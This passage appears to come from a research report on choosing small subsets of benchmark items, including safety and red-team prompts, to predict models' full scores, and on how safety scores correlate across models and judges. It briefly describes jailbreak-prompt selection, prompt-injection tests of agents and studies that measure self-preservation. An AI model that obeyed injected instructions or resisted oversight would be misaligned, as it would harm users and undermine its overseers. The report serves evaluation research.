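Rubinstein and colleagues tested the method on 424 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 382 of them for selection and training. They split the models by release date, but a random split gave almost the same rank correlation on MMLU (0.986, compared with 0.987 for the split by date). The table separates the effect of the questions from that of the predictor, a random forest that uses all of a model's answer probabilities on the 100 questions. Errors are average absolute errors in points.

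| Benchmark | Random questions, plain average | Random questions, random forest | Questions with most disagreement, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.45 | 1.81 | 1.07 |
| HellaSwag | 2.85 | 1.36 | 1.01 |
| Winogrande | 3.60 | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| ARC | 2.61 | 1.72 | 1.47 |

On MMLU, the better predictor reduces error by 1.64 points, and the better questions reduce it by another 0.74. The predictor contributes more than the selection on all four benchmarks. A tester who has only a plain average and 100 random questions should therefore improve the predictor before changing how the questions are selected. DISCO needs the probabilities of a fixed set of answers, so it can't be applied directly to prompts that ask for free text.

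A third approach is to search over whole subsets. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces EssenceBench, which does this with a genetic algorithm. EssenceBench first removes questions that are near-duplicates in wording or in the pattern of models' answers. It then starts from random subsets of k questions and, for each subset, fits a curve that predicts a model's accuracy on the full benchmark from its accuracy on the subset. The algorithm mixes questions from the subsets with the smallest errors, makes some random changes and repeats the process. Later rounds regroup the questions by how much they contributed to the best subsets.

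Unlike greedy selection, a genetic algorithm can discard an early choice that turns out badly, but it doesn't guarantee the quality of its result. Wang and colleagues used one to choose 100 MMLU questions, which predicted held-out models' accuracy with a root-mean-square error of 1.83 points, compared with 2.29 for random questions. They did not compare it with a greedy method, so it's unknown whether the genetic algorithm predicts better than greedy selection.

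The paper is inconsistent about how well such a small subset preserves rankings. The 2025 abstract reports that with 50 of HellaSwag's roughly 10,000 questions, 95% of models move in rank by at most 5% of the number of models, but the results section gives 10% instead of 5%. Wang and colleagues' ICLR conference abstract also gives 5%.

### Benchmarks with unequal costs

MMLU subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions, so two sets of five subjects can differ greatly in size. Smola compared three selection methods under a fixed limit on the number of questions. With a limit of 1% of MMLU's 14,042 questions, greedy facility location by gain per question reached an R² of 0.836, random choice reached 0.707, and facility location that ignored question counts reached 0.373.

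The middle figure is far below random because a one percent budget is 140 questions, enough for only one subject, and the method that ignores subject size chooses a poor one. It goes down its usual list and takes the first subject that fits. The subjects at the top are too large, so it takes one of the two small mathematics subjects, which were listed only because the subjects above them covered them poorly. The method that accounts for size chooses a small subject that predicts the others well. Its R² of 0.836 is close to the 0.860 of the best single subject of any size.

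Choosing the subjects with the fewest questions first also works well on MMLU. At budgets from 2% to 5%, it was slightly better than facility location by gain per question, though by no more than 0.006 in R². Many small subjects cover the general factor about as well as a few carefully chosen ones. This approach does worse if each benchmark also takes a fixed amount of work to set up and check the output, because it selects so many benchmarks. On MTEB, where tasks range from 100 to almost 9 million text samples, facility location by gain per sample was not significantly better than facility location that ignored task size.

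The choice of unit for the budget also matters. Across the benchmarks in HELM's MMLU suite, the number of test questions is a good guide to the number of tokens a model has to process (rank correlation 0.83). On HELM Lite, which mixes different kinds of task, the correlation is only 0.14, so a budget in questions could be a poor guide to the number of tokens processed. Smola found that measuring benchmark size in tokens helped more often than it hurt, but not at every budget.

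Smola compared whole benchmarks with random samples of questions from all benchmarks, using 395 models with results for 28,659 individual questions. For budgets of 800 questions or more, whole benchmarks chosen by gain per question predicted the full set of scores significantly better than the same number of random questions. The comparison did not include carefully chosen individual questions, which might do better than either.

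### How much selection adds over random choice

Random selection is a strong baseline. Facility location was significantly better than random in only half of Smola's 32 combinations. Random selection does well because benchmarks are redundant, which is also why a suite can be shortened. Two principal components explain 90% of the variance on MMLU, and almost any five subjects capture both. The hub method, which picks the most correlated benchmarks and ignores redundancy, did worse than random selection, with an R² of 0.875 against 0.890 when each used five MMLU subjects.

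Selection helps most when the suite is very small. On MTEB, facility location leads random choice by 0.157 in R² with one task but by only 0.023 with five, a difference that is not statistically significant. On MMLU, the lead falls from 0.109 with one subject to 0.029 with five and stays about the same with ten. Choosing five MMLU subjects carefully instead of at random lowers the typical prediction error on an unselected subject from 0.33 to 0.28 standard deviations.

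The advantage over random choice also depends on how many different things the benchmarks measure. With five benchmarks, it is 0.093 on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has six quite different benchmarks, and 0.169 on Epoch AI's collection.

Five MMLU subjects chosen by facility location (0.919) predict the rest slightly better than ten random ones (0.911), and the same is true on MERGED (0.614 against 0.604). On MTEB, five tasks chosen by explained variance (0.790) match ten random ones (0.784). Careful selection therefore roughly halves the suite needed at this size, provided that the correlations are well estimated.

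The advantage lasts longer with individual questions. The table shows the prediction errors Wang and colleagues report, in points of accuracy, with random questions first and EssenceBench second.

| Questions | MMLU | GSM8K (school mathematics) | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.50 / 2.41 | 3.69 / 2.77 | 2.57 / 2.26 |
| 100 | 2.29 / 1.83 | 2.85 / 1.67 | 1.81 / 1.57 |
| 200 | 1.91 / 1.11 | 1.95 / 0.86 | 1.20 / 1.06 |
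| 500 | 1.17 / 0.60 | 1.04 / 0.38 | 0.83 / 0.51 |

With 500 questions, the search still cuts the error by 39% to 64%, but the error is already small by then, so the reduction is only 0.3 to 0.7 points. That makes no difference when two checkpoints are five points apart, but it could matter when a model is within a point of a release threshold. On GSM8K, the parts of EssenceBench that regroup questions by their contribution stop helping beyond about 400 questions, so a plain genetic search does equally well above that size.

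A selection method cannot be expected to cover a type of test that its objective leaves out. Smola removed one type of MTEB task at a time, selected five tasks from the others, and used them to predict the missing type. Facility location did no better than random choice (R² of 0.668 against 0.676). R² rose to 0.707 when the objective included the missing type as a target, though its tasks still could not be selected.

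## Tests on safety benchmarks and red-team prompts

Two studies from 2026 tested small sets of safety items on held-out models. Both used item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for designing exams, to choose the items that most precisely measure a model's general tendency to behave safely. One of their methods is greedy and has a submodular objective. Neither study used forward regression, so there is still no direct test of greedy selection for R² on safety scores.

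### Item response theory and Fisher information

Spagliardi and colleagues treat each language model as an exam candidate and each prompt as a question. A safe response counts as 1 and any other as 0. In the two-parameter IRT model, the probability of a safe response to item j is

P_j(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j(θ − b_j)))

Here θ is the model's latent safety ability. The difficulty b_j is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of responding safely, and the discrimination a_j is how sharply that chance rises with ability. One unit above the difficulty, a model responds safely 73% of the time if a_j = 1 and 95% if a_j = 3. Fitting this equation to a score matrix gives an ability for every model and two parameters for every item.

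Fisher information measures how much a response to the item narrows down θ:

I_j(θ) = a_j² · P_j(θ) · (1 − P_j(θ))

An item's information is highest when the model is equally likely to pass or fail it. An item with discrimination a = 2 and difficulty b = 0 has an information of 1 for a model with safety θ = 0, but only 0.07 for a safer model with θ = 2. An item with a = 1 and b = 2 has an information of 0.25 for the safer model.

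If responses are independent given the ability θ, the total information is the sum of the information from each item. The standard error of the estimated ability is then about 1 divided by the square root of that total, so halving the error requires four times the information.

The adaptive method runs the most informative item for the current estimate of θ, updates the estimate from the response, and repeats. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) developed it for capability benchmarks. In that paper's comparisons on training checkpoints, the method's estimates fluctuated about two to eight times less than scores on random items.

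Adaptive testing gives each model different items. For testers who want one fixed set, Spagliardi and colleagues propose two main alternatives. Total Fisher adds up each item's information over the training models, ranks the items once and takes the top k. Marginal Fisher is a greedy method that adds, at each step, the item that most reduces the sum of the training models' standard errors.

Total Fisher and Marginal Fisher can select considerably different sets. Suppose each item of type A has an information of 1 for model 1 and 0 for model 2, while each item of type B has 0 for model 1 and 0.9 for model 2. Total Fisher fills the set with type A items, which provide no information about model 2. Marginal Fisher selects one type A item and then a type B item, because a second type A item would add little to what the tester already knows about model 1.

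### Results on six benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues tested these methods on six benchmarks with 29 to 82 models each. In each of 70 to 100 random splits, they held out ten models and used the rest to fit the IRT model and choose the items. They then used Spearman's ρ to measure how closely the small set's ranking of the held-out models matched the full benchmark's, and averaged the results over the splits. With ten models, ρ is 0.90 if four models are each two places away from their correct rank, and 0.70 if the safest model swaps places with the sixth.

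They also adapted Anchor Point, which picks items that minimise the total distance from each item to its nearest pick, with distance defined as 1 minus the correlation. This is the same as maximising facility location with plain correlations, although the search swaps items instead of adding them greedily. The table gives results at the set size where the adaptive method first reached 0.90, which it never did on SafetyBench. Choosing the size this way slightly favours the adaptive method.

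| Benchmark | Items used | Adaptive | Marginal Fisher (greedy) | Anchor Point | Total Fisher | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
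| WMDP (biology) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

The greedy set clearly beat random choice on the first three benchmarks but not on the other three. On HarmBench, random items did slightly better, and on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to bioweapons, the two were practically equal. On SafetyBench, random choice reached 0.90 with about 556 items, fewer than any other method needed. The IRT methods beat random choice there only for very small sets, reaching about 0.71 against 0.46 with 19 items.

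AIR-Bench 2024 is the most favourable case, but random selection shrinks the test set nearly as much there. Random selection reaches 0.93 with 38 items, 99.3% fewer than the full benchmark. Most of the reduction comes from redundancy in the benchmark, and careful selection further lowers the number of responses needed from a few dozen to about ten. That further reduction matters if each response is expensive, as in agent tests, but hardly at all for single prompts.

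The six items also leave at least 308 of the benchmark's 314 risk categories untested, so the result shows only that models' overall ranks are easy to recover.

The failure on SafetyBench seems to come from the choice of items. Spagliardi and colleagues also reached 0.97 when they estimated ability from random items with the same IRT model, so the scoring isn't the cause. The small number of models may be. With ten of the 29 held out, 19 models remain to estimate the discrimination of 11,435 items, and some items will look highly discriminating by chance. A method that selects the items with the highest values will include many of these.

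*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* measured this effect on other benchmarks. It split the models in half, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and estimated their discrimination again in the other. The items kept 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench without priors to restrain extreme estimates, and 68% and 76% with suitable priors. Spagliardi and colleagues also used a prior, but a weak one may not be enough for 19 models.

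A second possible cause is that the most discriminating items all measure the same few of SafetyBench's seven categories. With 68 items, a variant of Marginal Fisher that picks items in turn from four difficulty levels raised ρ on SafetyBench from 0.68 to 0.84, which gives some support to the idea that the selected items were too similar. But the variant did worse than the unconstrained version on AIR-Bench 2024 (0.84 against 0.88) and SimpleSafetyTests (0.84 against 0.90), so spreading items over difficulty levels does not always help.

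### Predicting the scores themselves

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested how well small sets of items predict both scores and rankings, using eight benchmarks and up to 192 models. Each of 20 random splits held out a quarter of the models, and a regression fitted on the rest predicted the held-out models' full scores from each small set. Random sets used the same regression and had the same number of items from each benchmark, so the comparison isolates the choice of items better than one with a plain average would.

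The study built a fixed 25-item test for each of three traits it found in the scores, choosing items with high information across the models' range of ability.

| Trait | Error, selected | Error, random | ρ, selected | ρ, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

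Selection reduced the root-mean-square error by 24% for refusal strictness and by 3% for contextual harm. For a combined score over all eight benchmarks, the fixed test beat random choice at 10 to 50 items but did worse with more than 50.

Adaptive testing had a larger advantage. Ten adaptively chosen items predicted scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. The advantage shrank to between 4% and 21% with 25 items. With 50 items, random choice did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

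The HarmBench result appears to conflict with that of Spagliardi and colleagues, who found no advantage over random choice for ranking models. But the two studies used different models and versions of the item set. A method can also predict scores more accurately without ranking ten models any better.

Random choice probably catches up because its errors are mostly sampling error, which shrinks steadily as the set grows. A set chosen for information about one trait also has an error that doesn't shrink in the same way. If a model fails mainly on prompts that have little to do with that trait, the estimate of its score will be too high, however precisely the tester knows θ. A tester who can easily collect a hundred or more responses may therefore do best with a random sample, stratified by benchmark or category.

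### The guarantee for Marginal Fisher

Spagliardi and colleagues state no guarantee for their greedy method, but one follows from its objective. Their ability estimates assume that θ has a normal prior distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which contributes an information of 1 before the model has answered anything. After the items in S, model m has a standard error of

SE_m(S) = 1 / √(1 + Σ_{j in S} I_j(θ_m))

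The value of a set is how much it reduces these errors, summed over the training models:

f(S) = Σ_m [1 − SE_m(S)]

This reduction in error is 0 for the empty set, and it never falls when an item is added, because information can't be negative. It is also submodular. For a single model, the reduction is 1 − 1/√(1 + t), where t is the information collected so far. This function flattens as t grows. An item with an information of 1 reduces the error by 0.293 if it comes first, by 0.130 if t is already 1, and by 0.077 if t is 2. Summing these reductions over models preserves diminishing returns, so the 1978 theorem applies and greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the largest possible reduction.

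The selection formula in the paper omits the prior, so the error before the first pick is infinite and the theorem does not apply directly. It still applies from the second pick onwards, so given the first item, the remaining picks achieve at least 63% of the best further reduction in error.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove the same guarantee for a similar objective in *CalibratedRubric*. They select criteria for grading long answers by maximising the average of log(1 + information) over a range of abilities. The logarithm also flattens as information accumulates. On one set of financial tasks, their greedy method needed 49 criteria to reach a target rank correlation, while random selection needed 131.

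Greedy selection can achieve 63% of the best possible reduction in error and still leave a large error. If the best set would lower a model's standard error from 1 to 0.20, greedy selection might lower it only to 0.49, which means its items provide about an eighth as much information as the best set. The bound computed after the run is more useful here, since γ is 1. For example, if 20 greedy items have reduced the average error by 0.75 and the 20 largest remaining gains add up to 0.05 per model, no set of 20 can reduce it by more than 0.80. The greedy set therefore achieves at least 93.75% of the best possible reduction.

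Unlike the guarantee for R², this one doesn't depend on the correlations between items, because the IRT model assumes that responses are independent given θ, as Chen and colleagues note. Near-duplicate prompts violate this assumption. Suppose two break-in prompts are rewordings of each other and each has an information of 1 for some model. According to the formula, running both lowers the standard error to 0.58. But if the model always responds to both in the same way, the second adds nothing and the error stays at 0.71. Greedy selection for R² would skip the second prompt because of its correlation with the first, whereas Marginal Fisher may select both. Testers should therefore remove near-duplicates before using Marginal Fisher.

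The guarantee also concerns the precision of θ for the training models, calculated from estimated item parameters. It does not cover how accurately θ predicts a new model's aggregate score, so greedy selection can have a 63% guarantee on SafetyBench and still predict that score less accurately than random selection.

Safety may also involve several traits, in which case Fisher information is a matrix. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) points out that maximising its diagonal entries no longer minimises the variance of the estimates. An item that measures a nuisance trait can make another item more useful, which is the suppressor problem again. The simple proof of submodularity no longer works in general, but it still holds if every item measures only one trait and the traits are estimated separately.

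### Small sets of red-team probes

No published study appears to greedily select a small fixed set of red-team probes to predict a new model's overall attack success rate. The nearest evidence comes from results on HarmBench and Anthropic Red Team, which both consist of prompts written to elicit harmful responses. Greedy selection showed a clear gain over random choice on one and no gain on the other, so these results give little support for expecting it to do better reliably.

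*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a model's responses to between 1 and 100 probes to predict its attack success rate on the full set, which is the kind of overall safety score this report is about. The test uses 79 models, randomly split 200 times into 50 for training and 29 for testing. The main method places models with similar responses near each other on a map, predicts a new model's success rate from its position, and combines that prediction with the success rate on the probes. The comparison includes a one-parameter IRT model, the average of all training models and the average of models from the same developer.

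That study compares ways of turning probe responses into a prediction, so it doesn't show how much the choice of probes matters. The map is most useful when there are few probes, and the plain success rate does as well as the mixture when there are many. In the IRT studies, sophisticated methods also lose their advantage as the sample grows.

*Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) uses a group of development models to select a fixed subset from a large pool of attack prompts, but the goal is to find prompts that succeed often. Its best selection method reached a success rate of 81.8%, compared with 53.1% for random selection. Selecting this way makes the prompts worse for comparing models, a trade-off the paper reports. A pass-or-fail prompt that succeeds on 53% of models has a variance of 0.25, compared with 0.15 at 82% and zero at 100%. Testers therefore need different subsets of the pool for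 finding weaknesses and for predicting a score.

The compute needed for red-teaming also depends on the attack, which may take many attempts per prompt. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025) uses attacks that need little compute to predict how well a model resists an ensemble of six that need much more. Its data cover 33 open models, 300 harmful prompts and more than 7 million attempts. Replacing the attack may save more compute than dropping prompts, and a tester could do both by treating each pairing of a prompt with a low-compute attack as one item.

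The choice of target also matters. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), version 0.5 of the benchmark for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) ran each prompt first in its original form and then with a known attack applied, which shows how much the attack changes a model's behaviour. Greedy selection for R² can fail badly if the target is the drop between these two correlated scores, so a tester should keep both versions of each prompt together as a single item scored by the drop.

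### Rare and severe failures

The main safety objection to greedy selection is that it tends to leave out items that nearly every model passes, even though a failure on one of them may be the most important result of the evaluation. The same objection applies to every method that selects items by how well they distinguish models or predict an average.

On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models score above 0.95, so nearly every model passes most items. An item that a model passes with probability 0.99 has 4% of the information of an equally discriminating item at 0.50. It would need five times the discrimination to provide as much information. Spagliardi and colleagues first drop items with almost no variance. In tables of this size, those are the items on which all models get the same result.

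Suppose a new model fails three of the 1,000 items, all of which earlier models passed. A random set of 51 items has a 14.5% chance of including at least one of the three. A set chosen for information would almost certainly include none of them, because the selection avoids items that every earlier model passed. The predicted score would still be very accurate, because three failures lower the true score by only 0.003.

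Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that their binary scoring discards information about severity. On the four benchmarks graded by a judge model, they count a response as safe only if it gets the best possible grade, so a slightly careless answer and a dangerous one both score 0. Chen and colleagues likewise argue that safety-critical tasks call for a measure of expected loss from violations, because ordinary information measures weight errors in both directions equally.

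IRT distinguishes models that have nearly the same high score, which helps with ranking but doesn't make rare failures easier to find. The models above 0.95 on Anthropic Red Team have estimated abilities from 1.19 to 6.06, and models scoring 0.957 and 0.999 are almost five units apart in ability. Those two scores correspond to 43 failures and one failure, so a model's position near the top depends on a handful of responses. At an ability of θ = 6, an item with a difficulty of 0 provides only a hundredth of its maximum information.

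A small set is also weak evidence that failures are rare. If a model passes 25 randomly chosen items, its true failure rate could still be as high as 11% (at 95% confidence). Passing 1,000 lowers that limit to 0.3%. No method of selecting items for prediction can replace a large random sample, because the prediction relies on the new model failing in the same ways as earlier ones.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that the model produces a given harmful output for each query in a sample, then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to the much larger number of queries in deployment. The method could forecast how often especially bad queries would occur even when the evaluation contained none. It needs a good sample of the extreme cases, because a moderate underestimate of the tail led to an extreme underestimate of the frequency. A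 tester could spend part of the money saved by a small suite on a large sample for this method.

### Mandatory items and separate targets

The simplest remedy is to include some items regardless of their predictive value. For example, a developer might include every prompt about the most severe harms and let greedy selection choose the rest.

Including mandatory items has little effect on the theory. If f is submodular, the value a set adds to the mandatory items is also submodular, so greedy selection reaches at least 63% of the best additional value for the remaining places. For R², the guarantee uses γ, with the mandatory items included in every set L. Starting from the mandatory items also prevents greedy selection from using picks on what those items already measure.

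The tester should report failures on mandatory items individually, because a single severe failure lowers an average over 100 items by one point, which is smaller than the typical prediction error.

Using a separate target for each harm category addresses another part of the objection. MLCommons already gives an overall safety grade and a grade for each hazard, so a tester could select items that predict all of them. Results in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* suggest that separate targets matter. Its 25-item truthfulness test recovered the ranking on the TruthfulQA benchmark with ρ = 0.73, but ρ fell to 0.60 when a single 25-item test had to cover all eight benchmarks.

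Categories or items can also be weighted by severity, so that greedy selection gains more from predicting the most severe failures. But a weight has no effect on an item that every earlier model passed, so such an item can enter the suite only if it is made mandatory.

### Selecting for the worst-predicted category

When a suite is chosen to maximise a sum over categories, good predictions for most categories can hide a very poor one for another. A cautious tester may prefer to maximise the value for the worst-predicted category. *Robust Submodular Observation Selection* (Krause, McMahan and colleagues, 2008) studies this problem for sensors, where the aim might be to limit the largest prediction error at any location.

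The minimum of several submodular objectives is generally not submodular, and greedy selection can do arbitrarily badly on it. The conference version, *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives*, gives an example that can be restated with test items. Item s₁ predicts category 1 perfectly and gives no information about category 2, and item s₂ does the reverse. Items t₁ and t₂ each add 0.01 to the value for both categories. Adding s₁ or s₂ first leaves the minimum at 0, so greedy selection takes t₁ and then t₂, for a minimum of 0.02. The best pair is s₁ and s₂, with a minimum of 1.

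No efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed positive share of the optimum for this problem with the same number of items, unless P = NP. Krause and colleagues therefore allow a larger set. Their algorithm, SATURATE, works as follows:

1. Choose a target level c that every category should reach.
2. Cap each category's value at c, so that exceeding the target earns nothing, and average the capped values. This average is submodular.
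3. Add items greedily until every category reaches c.
4. If this takes too many items, lower c. Otherwise, raise it and try again.

In the example with c = 1, item s₁ raises the average by 0.5 and t₁ raises it by 0.01, so the algorithm finds the best pair. In general, SATURATE uses at most α·k items to do at least as well in the worst category as the best k items. For objectives with whole-number values, α is 1 plus the logarithm of the largest total value of any single item across all categories. With seven categories scored from 0 to 100, α could be as high as 7.6, which would remove much of the benefit of a small suite.

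In practice, Krause and colleagues set α to 1, which gives up the guarantee, and still got good results. On 50 years of rainfall data from 167 locations, SATURATE chose much better sensor locations than greedy selection on the worst-case objective, and its average error was comparable to that of locations chosen to minimize average error.

A tester can apply the method to safety categories if each category's objective is submodular. Facility location and the reduction in IRT standard errors qualify, but R² does not when there are suppressors. The method protects categories that are hard to predict from the rest of the suite, but it can't protect against a severe failure within a category if no earlier model has failed in that way, so the mandatory items are still needed.

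## How safety scores vary together across models

If one general trait drives all safety scores, R² has diminishing returns and a few items can predict the aggregate well. If several unrelated traits drive them, a small suite may predict the average while missing some of the traits. Factor analysis helps tell these cases apart by estimating how many hidden traits it takes to reproduce the correlations between scores.

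### Three factors in eight benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* estimated 134 models' abilities on each of eight safety benchmarks and ran a factor analysis on the results. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the correlations badly, with an error (RMSEA) of 0.32, when researchers usually want less than 0.06. Two factors explained 69% of the variance and three explained 77%. The three-factor solution's error was also above 0.06, but it met another common criterion that the one- and two-factor solutions failed.

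| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC |

Refusal strictness and truthfulness have a correlation of 0.01, so knowing how strict a model is gives almost no help in predicting how truthful it is. A benchmark's label is a poor guide to which other benchmarks its scores vary with. For example, Do-Not-Answer is supposed to test whether models refuse harmful requests, but its scores vary with those on TruthfulQA.

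The third factor is less certain than the other two. When the study fitted a model to the 5,055 items, a second dimension improved the log-likelihood of held-out models' responses by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286, but BIC, a criterion that penalises extra parameters, was best with two dimensions. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by string matching, which checks a response for fixed pieces of text, so the contextual harm factor may partly reflect the scoring method.

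### One factor within a single benchmark

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used MultiJail, a benchmark of 315 prompts in ten languages, and found that models that refuse one kind of harmful request tend to refuse the others. The first eigenvalue of their data was 7.37 times the second, well above the ratio of 3 that they required for treating the data as having one dimension.

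This is compatible with the three-factor result. MultiJail consists of prompts intended to be harmful, so its single factor roughly corresponds to how strictly a model refuses. It has no tests of truthfulness or over-refusal that could reveal another factor. In the eight-benchmark study, too, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89. Zhang and colleagues also cite evidence that a single direction in a model's internal activations controls refusal, but that supports a common refusal factor rather than a common safety factor.

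The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 61 "model configurations" are 16 base models run with up to four sampling settings each. One judge, GPT-5.2, scored all responses with one rubric. On a second benchmark, XSafety, the ratio of eigenvalues was only 3.31, which Zhang and colleagues call borderline.

Random variation in responses can hide a common factor. In simulated data with exactly one factor, the first principal component explained 24% of the variance with one response per prompt, 73% with ten and over 85% with thirty. A tester who selects individual items from a table with one response per prompt will underestimate how strongly the items are related. This noise is unlikely to explain the three factors in the eight-benchmark study, because each ability estimate there uses at least 200 items.

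Scores on a broader range of behaviours can also share one dominant factor. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, manipulation and acceptance of human oversight. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others. The exception was self-preservation, where higher scores were associated with lower general alignment.

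Here too, a single judge (Claude Opus 4.5) scored everything on the same scale. Its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings on 50 scenarios, so they contain information about behaviour. But the judge and the human raters rarely agreed on which failures had occurred, even when their overall scores were similar. Without scores from a second judge on all the scenarios, it's hard to say how much of the general factor comes from the models and how much from the judge.

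### No clear factor in agent tests

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares benchmarks for AI agents, and 18 models had results on all three main ones. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and labels them safe or unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in the data it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks.

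The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. The correlation was 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Random variation between items probably doesn't explain these low correlations, because two halves of the same benchmark ranked models almost identically.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the three safety scores and two capability scores share a common factor. The first component of the rank correlations explained 41% of the variance. In random tables of the same size, the first component explains more than about 44% one time in twenty, so 41% was too low for the standard test to detect any factors. With only 18 models, this is weak evidence that no common factor exists, and Wang and colleagues make no claim either way.

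Their data also show that correlations from a small sample of models can be misleading. R-Judge and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 across 18. A quarter of random seven-model subsets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A greedy algorithm run on such a subset could select or skip a benchmark because of a chance correlation.

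A smaller study is consistent with this. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four benchmarks and found a Kendall's W of 0.10 (p = 0.94). W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated.

Much of the contrast with MultiJail arises because the benchmarks measure different things. Recognising danger in a record, ignoring an attacker and refusing a user are different skills. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models but correctly recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge. It may have scored well on AgentHarm partly because it could not finish harmful tasks.

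Tests of similar behaviour agree much better, even when their designs differ. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate test of harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, though with a wide 95% interval (0.17 to 0.97). The studies can therefore all be right, because a strong refusal factor exists but refusal is only one part of safety.

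### Selecting for the judge

The scoring method can also create or hide correlations. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the effect of the prompts from that of the scorer, meaning the judge model together with its instructions, rubric and threshold. They collected responses from 13 open models to five benchmarks of harmful requests, then scored each benchmark's responses with all five scorers.

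Changing the scorer moved a model's measured rate of unsafe responses more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompt sets. The scorer had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models (p = 0.05), a result Khan and Hadfield-Menell call suggestive.

In an extreme case, the ForbiddenQuestions scorer marked 97% of responses to its own prompts as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer marked about 12% of the same responses. The rubric matters as well as the judge model. Three of the scorers use GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but they marked 29%, 35% and 45% of these responses as unsafe.

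If a scorer is equally harsh on every model, its harshness doesn't affect greedy selection, because standardizing the scores removes any constant shift. A scorer that is harsher on some models than on others is a problem. This seems to happen in the rankings, where the safest model stayed among the top three in every comparison but one model fine-tuned for finance spanned nine positions.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also compared model rankings by harm category. For privacy, the average correlation was 0.29 between privacy items from different benchmarks and 0.69 between privacy items and other items from the same benchmark. If the scores mainly reflected the type of harm, the first correlation should be higher. Six of ten categories showed the same pattern as privacy, though the gap was under 0.03 for three of them. For fraud, the correlation was slightly higher between benchmarks (0.84) than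 within them (0.81). Part of the gap for privacy may come from benchmarks using the same label for different kinds of request, but a shared scorer and prompt style within each benchmark could also produce it.

An invented example shows how this can mislead greedy selection. Let F be a model's true safety and J the judge's tendency to favour that model's style, with F and J independent and each with variance 1. A large suite has equal numbers of two types of item:

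- type P: score = 0.7F + 0.1J + error
- type Q: score = 0.4F + 0.7J + error

The errors average out over many items, so the aggregate is proportional to 0.55F + 0.4J. A type P item has a correlation of 0.62 with this aggregate and a type Q item has 0.74, so greedy selection picks type Q first. However, type P measures true safety much better (its correlation with F is 0.7, compared with 0.4 for type Q). The high R² is correct for the aggregate as this judge scores it, but much of it comes from the judge's preferences.

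Using a second judge for the target is a better check than holding out models, because held-out models don't reveal the problem if the same judge scores them. If the second judge has independent preferences but the same weights, the correlation with the target becomes 0.57 for type P and 0.32 for type Q, and greedy selection picks type P. Testers can have the second judge rescore stored responses without running the models again. A second judge won't remove preferences that both judges share, so some human ratings are still useful.

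A shared prompt format can have a similar effect. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items. Open-ended scores were 4.8 percentage points higher on a bias benchmark and 19.6 points higher on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The two versions also used different scoring methods, so these differences combine the effects of format and scoring.

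Such a change matters most for selection when it affects models differently. Gringras tested a system that splits a task among several calls to a model and drops the answer options from most of them. On the same sycophancy items, the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 16.8 points and that of Llama 4 rose by 18.8. Items that share a format can therefore correlate because models react differently to the format, and a suite chosen from one format may not predict scores in another.

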